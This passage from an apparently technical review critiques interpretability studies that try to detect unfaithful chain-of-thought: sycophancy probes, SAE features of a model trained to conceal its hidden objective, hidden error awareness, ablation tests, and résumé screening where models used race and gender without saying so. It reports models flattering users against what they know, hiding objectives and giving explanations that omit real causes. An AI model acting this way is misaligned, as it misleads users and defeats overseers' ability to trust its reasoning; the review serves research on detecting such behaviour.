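| Corrects the user | 1.65 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrects the user on a very familiar fact | 2.40 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The last row gets a high H although the explanation is honest, because T alone can raise the score. Standardising also makes T and F average zero over the batch, so H averages zero too, whether the model gave in to every user or to none. H can therefore rank the cases in a batch but can't show how many are hypocritical.

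### Results on three models

The researchers dropped every response without a proper verdict, which left between 51 and 400 usable cases per model from up to 1,000 questions. The 96-token limit on responses probably cut off many of the longer explanations before they reached a verdict.

The baseline is the model's leaning before it writes anything, measured as the log-probability of the agreeing verdict minus that of the disagreeing one. The table gives AUROC scores for detecting agreement with the user, with 5th to 95th percentile intervals for H. Flipping the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, and the last two columns apply that flip to the published figures.

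| Model | H | Baseline | Baseline, reversed | F alone, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 0.731 (0.685–0.776) | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.549 (0.486–0.614) | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.587 (0.520–0.647) | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.639 |

On Qwen, the baseline ranks cases backwards, which still carries information, and reversing its scores removes H's advantage. This weakens Shiromani and colleagues' conclusion that H consistently beats the baseline. Angdembay and colleagues handled the same problem more openly. When a step-deletion metric scored 0.349 against human labels, they also reported the reversed figure, 0.651, and labeled both. Choosing the sign after seeing the results inflates a score slightly, but not enough to matter here.

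The Qwen interval includes 0.5, so H may be no better than guessing on that model. Llama's interval narrowly excludes 0.5, but the interval for only the cases in which the model supposedly knew the truth (0.479 to 0.633) includes it. These are all 90 percent intervals, and the more usual 95 percent intervals would be wider.

Gemma's result is far from chance, but the gap between belief and explanation doesn't seem to produce it. On Gemma and Llama, F alone with its sign reversed does better than H, so subtracting F from T made detection worse. Shiromani and colleagues call F a poor and sometimes misleading indicator, but its unreversed AUROC of 0.237 on Gemma is a fairly strong signal, because sycophantic explanations have low scores.

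F also has an unfair advantage over the baseline, which uses only the prompt. F is computed from an average over the whole response, including the final line, where the model states whether it agrees with the user. That verdict is what the score is supposed to detect, and anyone who read the line would get every case right. A fairer test would exclude the verdict from the average and compare F with a text classifier that reads the same sentences.

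### Who counts as knowing the truth

Shiromani and colleagues also report AUROC scores for "hypocritical sycophancy", where the model agrees with the user although it knows better: 0.739 for Gemma, 0.550 for Qwen and 0.558 for Llama. They define a model as "knowing" a fact if the truth probe classifies the neutral true claim as true, so if the probe classified every claim as true, the model would count as knowing every fact. They don't report the probe's accuracy. Qwen's interval is identical to three decimal places with and without the knowledge filter, which suggests that the filter removed almost nothing.

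The probe's training prompts and the pressured cases also seem to come from the same pool of questions. With thousands of features and at most 2,000 prompts, a probe can partly memorise which claims are true. A high T would then reflect the researchers' labels rather than what the model represented as true.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether a model's explanation matches its internal state when it answers the user, because T comes from a separate conversation in which nobody has claimed anything. A model might recognise Canberra there but later be persuaded by a confident user, in which case its explanation could be accurate. To distinguish a model that gives in from one that changes its estimate, researchers would have to read the truth direction for both answers while the model is under pressure. They would also need users who are sometimes right, because agreement, error and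 flattery look the same in this benchmark, where the user is always wrong.

The low F scores of sycophantic explanations do support the truth interpretation. The neutral prompts end just before a yes or a no, so v might instead mean "about to say yes", but then sycophantic explanations should score high, since they tell the user yes. Shiromani and colleagues use "internal belief" only as shorthand for alignment with a learned direction.

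The results depend heavily on the SAE. SAEs trained from scratch on the sycophancy task gave AUROC scores of about 0.53 on the same benchmark, below the baseline for two of three models. Fine-tuning existing SAEs on paired neutral and pressured responses gave 0.964 on Gemma-7B and 0.943 on Mistral-7B. The researchers say this training aligns the two representations, but the loss they print is the inner product of the two codes, and minimising it pushes them apart. They warn that an SAE tuned this way is a specialised detector that may not work on other tasks. Until someone tests one on other forms of pressure, the high scores are weak evidence about unfaithfulness in general.

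### What an AUROC of 0.73 means in use

Suppose that a company screens 1,000 answers, of which 100 are sycophantic, with a detector as good as H on Gemma. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 puts the two averages about 0.87 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them catches 67 percent of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 33 percent of the honest ones:

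true alarms = 0.67 × 100 = 67

false alarms = 0.33 × 900 = 297

A reviewer would have to read 364 flagged answers to find 67 sycophantic ones, or 18 percent, compared with 10 percent if they picked answers at random. A stricter threshold that flags only 5 percent of honest answers produces 45 false alarms, but it catches just 22 of the 100 sycophantic answers. So the score could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it is much too weak to judge a single answer.

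### Comparing graphs of the reasoning

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute a more elaborate mismatch score in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They select a few informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and trace which features contributed to them. They then compress each trace into a vector and link the vectors into a graph of the internal computation. A second graph represents the written reasoning, and the unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets from the human-labelled FaithCoT-Bench.

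The vectors in the second graph, however, come from the model's middle-layer activations, not directly from the text. These activations are averaged over each sentence and passed through a small network that makes them comparable with the traces. Both sides of the comparison are therefore internal, and a large distance could mean that this network aligned them badly.

Angdembay and colleagues found that 69 percent of the responses labelled unfaithful in the data they analysed had wrong answers. Predicting unfaithfulness solely from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the algorithmic text-based metrics they tested. A detector can therefore do well on such data by recognising mistakes, and researchers can rule this out only by scoring right and wrong answers separately.

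### Concealing and confessing replies

Comparing two replies to the same prompt removes the need for a truth direction. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* builds on an earlier comparison of this kind, which used the open copy of the auditing-game model. The data used to train this model to hide its objective contain 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that reveals it. Hoffend ran both replies through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50 and encoded the averages with an SAE of 65,536 features.

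With that many features, more than 3,000 would pass the usual significance cutoff of 0.05 by chance. Hoffend divided the cutoff by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction), and 43 features still passed, all of them more active on the concealing replies. The statistics need some fixing, because one of the five features Hoffend lists as passing has a p-value about six times the corrected cutoff. Hoffend also acknowledges using a test for unrelated samples, although the replies come in pairs.

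The features look fairly ordinary. One is active on stock phrases in which an AI describes what its designers made it for, and another on replies that praise the question and then avoid it. A reader can see both habits in the text, and a word count might separate the replies as well as the features do. The model was also reading replies from a dataset, not writing its own, so the features show how it represents evasive text, which may differ from what happens when it evades a question.

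The effect disappeared when Hoffend averaged over whole conversations. Hoffend takes this as evidence that the pattern belongs to the reply, but dilution is a simpler explanation. If the reply makes up a tenth of the conversation, averaging shrinks the difference about tenfold. The rest of the conversation is the same for both replies in a pair but varies between pairs, which adds noise to the unpaired test.

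Averaging before encoding can also hide features. Suppose a feature's match scores on four tokens are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the encoder subtracts 1 from each score and sets negative results to zero. Encoding each token first gives 2, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.75, which becomes negative after the subtraction and is set to zero. The list of 43 features is therefore probably incomplete, and features that appear on only a few tokens are the most likely to be missing.

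The follow-up is more informative because it runs the same replies through the model at successive stages of training, so differences in activation between stages can't come from the text. Each figure is the average activation on replies that conceal minus the average on replies that confess.

| Feature | Original Llama | After documents about reward-model biases | After training to exploit the biases | After concealment training |
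|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, then deflection | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Number 33404, no clear label | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

The first two features rise sharply with concealment training, which fits the view that the model learned to deflect questions. Hoffend tentatively interprets feature 33404 as an early "hide this" signal. The correlation makes that seem unlikely, because the feature's difference is largest before any concealment training, when the model still confessed easily.

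In Singhal and Kumar's hint-hiding model, two features were active on every prompt they tested, and neither was ever active in the original model. They suggest these features may be part of a hiding mechanism. But a feature for the model's new answer format would show the same pattern.

### Features that accompany mistakes

Other studies compare correct and incorrect reasoning, which they label by checking the work. Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, examined how SAE activations relate to logical inconsistencies, invented facts and arithmetic mistakes. They present this as an initial step. A feature that accompanies arithmetic mistakes may help to cause them, but it could also be a response to a wrong number already written, or simply to difficult arithmetic. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity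 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more general doubt about whether SAE features are meaningful at all.

Later studies changed the unit of comparison. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built an SAE that represents whole steps, because mistakes tend to belong to a step rather than a single token. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, and found a strong signal of reasoning errors.

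The closest match to a gap between knowledge and statement comes from simple addition. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave models three-digit sums and found that probes could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. The model may have computed the correct answer and still written the wrong one, but the probe might instead have done the addition itself, because the activations also encode the two numbers in the question.

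*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about longer reasoning, that models detect their own errors and conceal them. Yuan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a maths solution would be wrong. On new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of about 0.95, while probes for the other four models tested this way scored between 0.72 and 0.85. When asked for their confidence, models rated their wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and their correct ones 4.87. After only the first step of reasoning, a probe scored 0.79 and a simple text classifier scored 0.59.

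Problem difficulty could explain much of this, as it could for the hint probes. To test this, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The wrong ones had higher error scores on average, though the difference was moderate in three models and slight in the fourth. They also used the probe to choose the best of twelve attempts at each problem. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its choices were correct 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than random. An AUROC of 0.95 across problems evidently doesn't mean the probe can tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

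### Detecting an error without predicting the answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, study what a model represents separately from what happens to its answer. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier steps with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to a result or multiplying it by 10. They then trained probes to tell the corrupted contexts from the clean ones.

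The probes scored an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants. They also scored at least 0.91 on kinds of error left out of their training, so they hadn't just learned to detect one type of unusual number. But the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting which corrupted contexts would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. The models represented the corruption, but the strength of that signal was almost no help in predicting whether the corruption would affect the answer.

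This doesn't show that the models ignored the signal. The probes' confidence was so high on nearly every corrupted case that it varied too little to predict much, and a probe trained on failures might have found a different direction. The models also solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems, and corruption lowered that by 4 to 8 percentage points, so most of their failures had other causes. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the corruption is decodable, not that the models use it.

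The same limit applies to the Hypocrisy Gap and the concealment features. With good controls for wording, difficulty and correctness, a correlation can show that a model's activations carry information its explanation leaves out, and researchers can use it to choose which features to test. But even a perfectly correlated feature might only reflect an outcome already determined elsewhere in the model. Ruling that out requires an intervention like the one in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, in which Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped features between runs with and without a chain of thought.

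## Switching features off or transplanting them

Interventions test whether a model uses a feature by changing the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same. Ablation removes a feature from a run. Transplanting, usually called activation patching, copies a feature's value from one run into another to see whether it can change the second run's answer.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

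In an early demonstration, described in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting profession, gender or both. On balanced test data, its output matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession only 61.9 percent of the time.

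To find the features responsible, the researchers estimated each feature's indirect effect. If m is some measure of the output, a is the feature's value and a′ is a replacement value, then

effect = m(run with a set to a′) − m(original run)

For the classifier, a′ was zero. Running the model again for every feature in a large dictionary would take too long, but one pass backwards through the network gives an estimate for all of them:

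estimated effect = (rate of change of m with a) × (a′ − a)

This fails if the rate changes along the way. Suppose m stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit of a. Moving a from 0 to 4 changes m by 3, but the estimate is zero because the rate at the starting point is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the rate at ten points between the starting and ending values. In this example, eight of the ten points lie above 1, so the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, close to the true effect.

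This search produced 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and at the tokens whose probabilities changed when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and ablated them.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
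| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier got wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The improvement shows that the original classifier relied on the removed features. The researchers used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, but they knew gender was the problem because they had built it in. The same approach failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

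A later method, described in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), matched or slightly beat these results on three language models, using fewer features and less computing time. But this test uses a classifier that gives no reasons, so it can't show whether a model leaves reasons out of its stated reasoning.

### Transplanting features into a direct answer

Chen and colleagues at Leiden University (not the group that ran the 2025 hint experiments) tried to connect features to reasoning. They gave Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-2.8B problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, in two formats. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other put three worked solutions before it. They encoded the activations from both runs with SAEs, replaced some feature values in the plain run with those from the worked-example run, decoded the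 result and let the model continue. They then measured

change = log P(correct answer after the transplant) − log P(correct answer before)

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, transplanting two features raised the log-probability by more than 2.5, which multiplies the probability by about 12. With more features, the gain fell to about 1.8, or a factor of 6. A larger dictionary gave gains of more than 3.2 with two features and about 2.4 with many. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same transplants mostly lowered the log-probability, by as much as 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in models that are large enough.

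The experiment supports much less than that, because it doesn't examine any reasoning the model wrote. The researchers recorded activations in layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. The worked-example prompt also put the problem in a question-and-answer format ending in "A:", while the plain prompt ended with the problem. The transplanted features might just carry a signal that an answer comes next, which would make numbers more likely, including the correct one. Transplanting features from the worked-example prompt for a different problem would test this. If those features helped equally, the original transplant would not be carrying anything about the solution.

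The models' weakness is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues don't report how many problems either model solved, but base models like these typically solve very few GSM8K problems, so there may be no successful reasoning to transplant. A twelvefold increase in the correct answer's probability can take it from 1 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000 and still leave the model unable to solve the problem.

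Surprisingly, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the runs. In one comparison, the gain was 4.3 with random features and 1.2 with the most different ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. But they trained a separate SAE for each format, so the tenth feature in one dictionary may not represent the same thing as the tenth in the other. If they matched features by position, as their formula implies, they may have assigned many values to unrelated directions.

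The reverse transplant, which put values from the plain run into the larger model's worked-example run, made little difference with the smaller dictionary. So the features that boosted the plain run were apparently not essential to the worked-example run they came from.

### Removing the features that two runs share

Wang and colleagues test whether a model's direct answer depends on features that are also active when it reasons first. They compare the model's activation just before it answers a question directly with its activation just before it answers after writing a chain of thought. One sparse autoencoder per layer encodes both runs, so each feature has the same meaning in both. They then remove the features active in both runs from the direct run and measure how much the probability of its answer falls.

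An invented loan decision shows how they measure overlap:

| Feature | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 3 | 3 |
| Religion stated | 1 | 1 |
| Formal letter | 1 | 0 |
| Long employment | 0 | 2 |

The first measure, the cosine similarity of the two lists, accounts for how strong each feature is, and here it is 10 / (√11 × √14) = 0.81. The second, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. The third, recall, takes the features active in the direct run, adds up their values after reasoning, and divides by the total of their values in the direct run, which gives 4/5 = 0.8.

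High debt and stated religion are active in both runs, so the ablation removes both from the direct run:

new activation = old activation − (3 × debt direction + 1 × religion direction)

Δp = P(answer before removal) − P(answer after removal)

If the probability of "reject" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, then Δp is 0.6. Wang and colleagues take a large Δp as evidence of faithfulness. They ran the test on five models and four datasets: GSM8K, the logic questions of LogiQA, and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. These are the average drops across layers:

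| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. The choice of layer can matter a lot, since Δp in Llama differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

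Overlap predicted these effects poorly. The researchers split the cases at the median, so half had a high Δp by definition. Among cases with high cosine similarity, 54 percent had a high Δp, which is only about 8 percent more in relative terms. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this difference ranged from −6 to 19 percent. Comparing features between two runs would therefore reveal almost nothing, on its own, about which ones matter.

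### How good the controls are

Removing many features at once could lower the answer's probability regardless of what the features represent. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the shared features with three random selections: features active in only one of the runs, features active only in the direct run, and direct-run features with about the same total activation as the shared features. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Easy, removing the shared features lowered the probability by 0.81, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the random selections. The difference was smaller for Llama on the same dataset, where the probability fell by 0.37, compared with 0.10 to 0.20.

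These controls are less strict than they look. On LogiQA, Llama had about 13 shared features on average but only 4 that were active in the direct run alone, so there were usually too few to draw a random set of equal size. The average pool was too small in 12 of the 20 combinations. The first control also includes features active only after reasoning, which are already zero in the direct run, so removing them should do nothing.

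When the researchers removed only those features to check their code, the probability still fell by 0.01 to 0.10 on average, so the procedure itself seems to lower it somewhat. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, this check should have had no effect but lowered the probability by 0.08, nearly half of the 0.17 drop for the shared features.

Removing the same number of the strongest features, shared or not, had about the same effect as removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that reuse between runs matters as much as strength. But if the strongest features are mostly the shared ones, the comparison can't show whether reuse or strength explains the effect.

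The largest drops suggest a different problem. ARC-Easy questions usually have four options, so a model that had lost all information about the question would still give each option a probability of about 0.25. An average drop of 0.92 leaves an average probability of at most 0.08. Removing about half of Qwen3-8B's active features may have made it switch confidently to another option or stop naming an option at all.

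The researchers tested whether the effect came from features for the answer letters. They recorded which features were active when the model read a letter by itself, and leaving those out of the ablation changed almost nothing. But the features active after reading "B" may differ from those active just before writing it. They also left out features shared on more than 90 percent of questions, since these probably reflect the multiple-choice format. The full effect remained in the Qwen models, but only 30 percent of it remained in Llama on LogiQA.

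The reverse test is more convincing for some models. When the researchers kept only the shared features and discarded the rest of the activation, the model recovered almost all of its original answer probability or exceeded it. Random sets of features of the same size recovered only 7 to 14 percent for the Qwen models. For Llama they recovered 92 to 94 percent, so the shared features did little better than random ones.

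### Why a shared cause may still be undisclosed

Wang and colleagues include only cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A chain of thought can help a model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, and they don't want to confuse better performance with faithfulness. The restriction is reasonable, but it excludes the cases in which the reasoning most clearly made a difference. It also excludes any bias that works by using the reasoning to lead the model to a different answer.

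In the remaining cases, the model could reach its answer without writing anything. Both runs are about to produce the same answer token, so they probably share features that affect it. A model that chose its answer first and then wrote a justification could therefore get as high a Δp as one whose reasoning led it to the answer.

A feature can influence the model's answer both with and without a chain of thought, yet never be mentioned in the text. In the invented loan decision, the model might rely on religion both when it answers directly and after it writes about the applicant's debt. Removing the shared features would then lower the probability of rejection, and religion's contribution would raise the faithfulness score even though the text omits it. Wang and colleagues describe what they measure as "causal cross-path feature reuse", which is more accurate than "faithfulness". To detect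 the omission, a researcher would have to remove the religion and debt features separately and compare each result with the text.

The researchers compared some shared features with the written reasoning in one example from each dataset, and report that some causally important ones did not appear there. One question was about the decline of Chinese folk art. The chain of thought was that folk art faced a crisis and the answer was therefore B. In layer 8, the shared features included one labelled as technical terminology for business and economic development, which had no counterpart in the reasoning. Removing all the shared features in that layer lowered the probability of B by 0.67.

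This is suggestive, but the 0.67 figure is for the whole set of features. The researchers labelled a few hand-picked features from the set and didn't remove them one at a time, so the business feature may have contributed nothing. Other unmentioned features concerned the style of exam questions, which nobody would expect a model to cite as a reason. The examples are candidates for omitted causes, and each would need its own ablation.

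### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied résumé screening, where an omission from a model's stated reasoning would matter to real people. They gave models résumés that differed only in signals of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name, and told the models not to discriminate. In simple test settings, this instruction almost eliminated bias. When the researchers added details about a real company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

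The researchers searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender in the conditions where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed significant bias. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed, and none of the reasoning acknowledged it. As with the loan applications, chance may explain some of these flips, but not the whole gap in interview rates.

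To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B. Using a separate set of synthetic prompts, they averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, one for race and one for gender. They rescaled each direction so that unusually variable entries didn't dominate it. Then, at every token and in every layer, they moved the activation to the midpoint between the groups:

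new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the two groups average 3.0 and 1.0 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 2.0. The edit moves candidates at 2.8 and 1.1 to 2.0 and leaves everything perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

The edit typically reduced the gap to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, represented one group, and Georgetown and Emory the other. A college can also signal prestige or region, but the researchers had derived the race direction from prompts without these college clues, so the result is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it.

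Together, the results come close to showing that a model represented race, used it and left it out of its reasoning. But Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning of commercial models and edited the activations of open ones, so they didn't show all three for any single model. Repeating both steps on one open model would address this. An equally large edit along an unrelated direction would help test whether the effect is specific to race, because disturbing every layer might weaken a bias for other reasons. However, the edit changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 percentage points, which is evidence against general disruption.

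### Damage from ablation

Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint because setting the race and gender components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Setting a component to zero can do more than remove a feature, because zero can be an unusual value. In the example with group averages of 3.0 and 1.0, later layers may never have received a zero in that direction during training.

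Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such edits on a common scale. They compare a prompt with a partner that differs only in the property of interest, and define the dose as

λ = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (partner's value − original value)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. If the original value is 3 and the partner's is 1, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, which moves it past the partner's value. For the other candidate, whose original value is 1 and whose partner's is 3, the same edit gives a dose of +2 and makes the original signal more extreme. Setting the activation to zero can therefore have opposite effects on the two candidates.

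The midpoint edit also lowered Gemma-3 12B's MMLU score by 3.7 percentage points and Gemma-3 27B's by 1.1, though the other two models lost less than half a point. If an auditor suppresses a model's recognition that it is being tested and its behaviour worsens, the auditor has to rule out similar damage as the cause.

### Backup pathways and counterweights

An ablation can also have too little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect and compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for removing individual heads within an attention layer, using text from the whole training distribution, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

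Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation usually isn't a backup switching on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal in these core neurons, they varied it in steps and measured how the contributions of later components changed. For most components, the relationship was close to a straight line:

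contribution = fixed part + γλ

When γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. It opposes the core neurons in the normal run, and opposes them less as their signal weakens. Suppose the core contributes 5 to the verdict, and a counterweight has a fixed part of 1 and a γ of −3. In the normal run, λ is 1, so the counterweight contributes −2 and the total is 3. With the core's signal removed, λ is 0, so the counterweight contributes +1 and the total is 1. The ablation lowers the total by only 2, although the core contributed 5 directly.

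Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. They chose components whose output was related to words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses reasonably well. The evidence mostly comes from one simple task, and a smooth response there doesn't rule out genuine backups in longer reasoning.

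A small drop doesn't show that a feature was unimportant. Editing the prompt as well can help, because deleting the sentence about religion from the loan application removes the information from every pathway. If that changes the decision but removing the religion feature doesn't, the information probably reached the decision by another route, or the feature captured only part of it.

### Features that could have caused the answer but didn't

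Like steering, transplants can make a feature look responsible for an answer it played no part in. The edited direction may also not work through the concept it appears to represent, as in the odd-number experiment. Chen and colleagues cite Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who warn that swapping values in part of the activation space can change the output for reasons unrelated to the intended feature. They also cite a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects are natural when a model distributes information over many directions, and that patching can still reveal useful structure. Both points seem right, and they make the choice of control more important than the size of the effect.

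To explain a particular answer, a researcher should ablate the feature at its actual strength in the run that produced the answer, then compare the result with control ablations in the same run.

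## Tracing the computation from question to answer

A researcher has to choose a feature before testing it by ablation, and a model can have hundreds of active features at a single token. An attribution graph narrows the choice by mapping which features influenced which others on the way to one output token. The researcher can then follow the computation from question to answer and decide what to ablate. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

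### From transcoders to a graph

An SAE shows which features are active at a layer, but not how they produce the features of later layers. The MLP blocks in between are hard to trace through because their neurons respond to multiple unrelated concepts. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features, so it can replace the block.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, the prediction for layer 3 is

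predicted MLP output = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃

Each D is a learned matrix. Training reduces the squared prediction error and penalises feature activity, much as in an SAE.

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token, and its predictions are still off by 21.7 percent on average. When the researchers replaced every MLP in a smaller 18-layer model with transcoder features, the modified model's next-token predictions matched the original's on only half of a test set that left out the easiest predictions.

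To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. They add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they keep the attention patterns fixed from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that both models reach it in the same way.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of influences:

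influence of A on B = activation of A × weight from A to B

Suppose the loan model has a feature that promotes the word "reject". "High debt" has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. "Religion stated" has an activation of 1.0 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. An error node adds 0.3. The total is 2.0, of which religion supplies 25 percent and the error node 15 percent. The error node's share is unexplained, and some or all of it could also come from religion.

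Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links. Researchers keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, which the researchers label and sort into groups of similar nodes by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test one, the researchers inhibit a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

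Inhibiting here usually means setting a feature to a negative multiple of its original value. If the effects are linear, flipping a feature to its opposite changes the output twice as much as removing it, so these tests can exaggerate how much the feature mattered in the original run. The procedure also guarantees some agreement between graph and test, because it holds the edited layers fixed. Lindsey and colleagues sensibly give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

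### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. In the graph, one path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same rough-size and last-digit features.

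When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. This doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1 and would give 98. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the digits. If the model were carrying, its tens would depend on its ones. But suppressing the last-digit features left the rough-size path mostly intact, and suppressing the rough-size features didn't affect the last-digit path, which is better evidence against carrying.

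Haiku wrote this explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. That fits Eftekharizadeh's suggestion that the computation behind an explanation may not use the representations behind the decision. One could test this suggestion by tracing the words "carried the 1" and checking whether the last-digit features influenced them.

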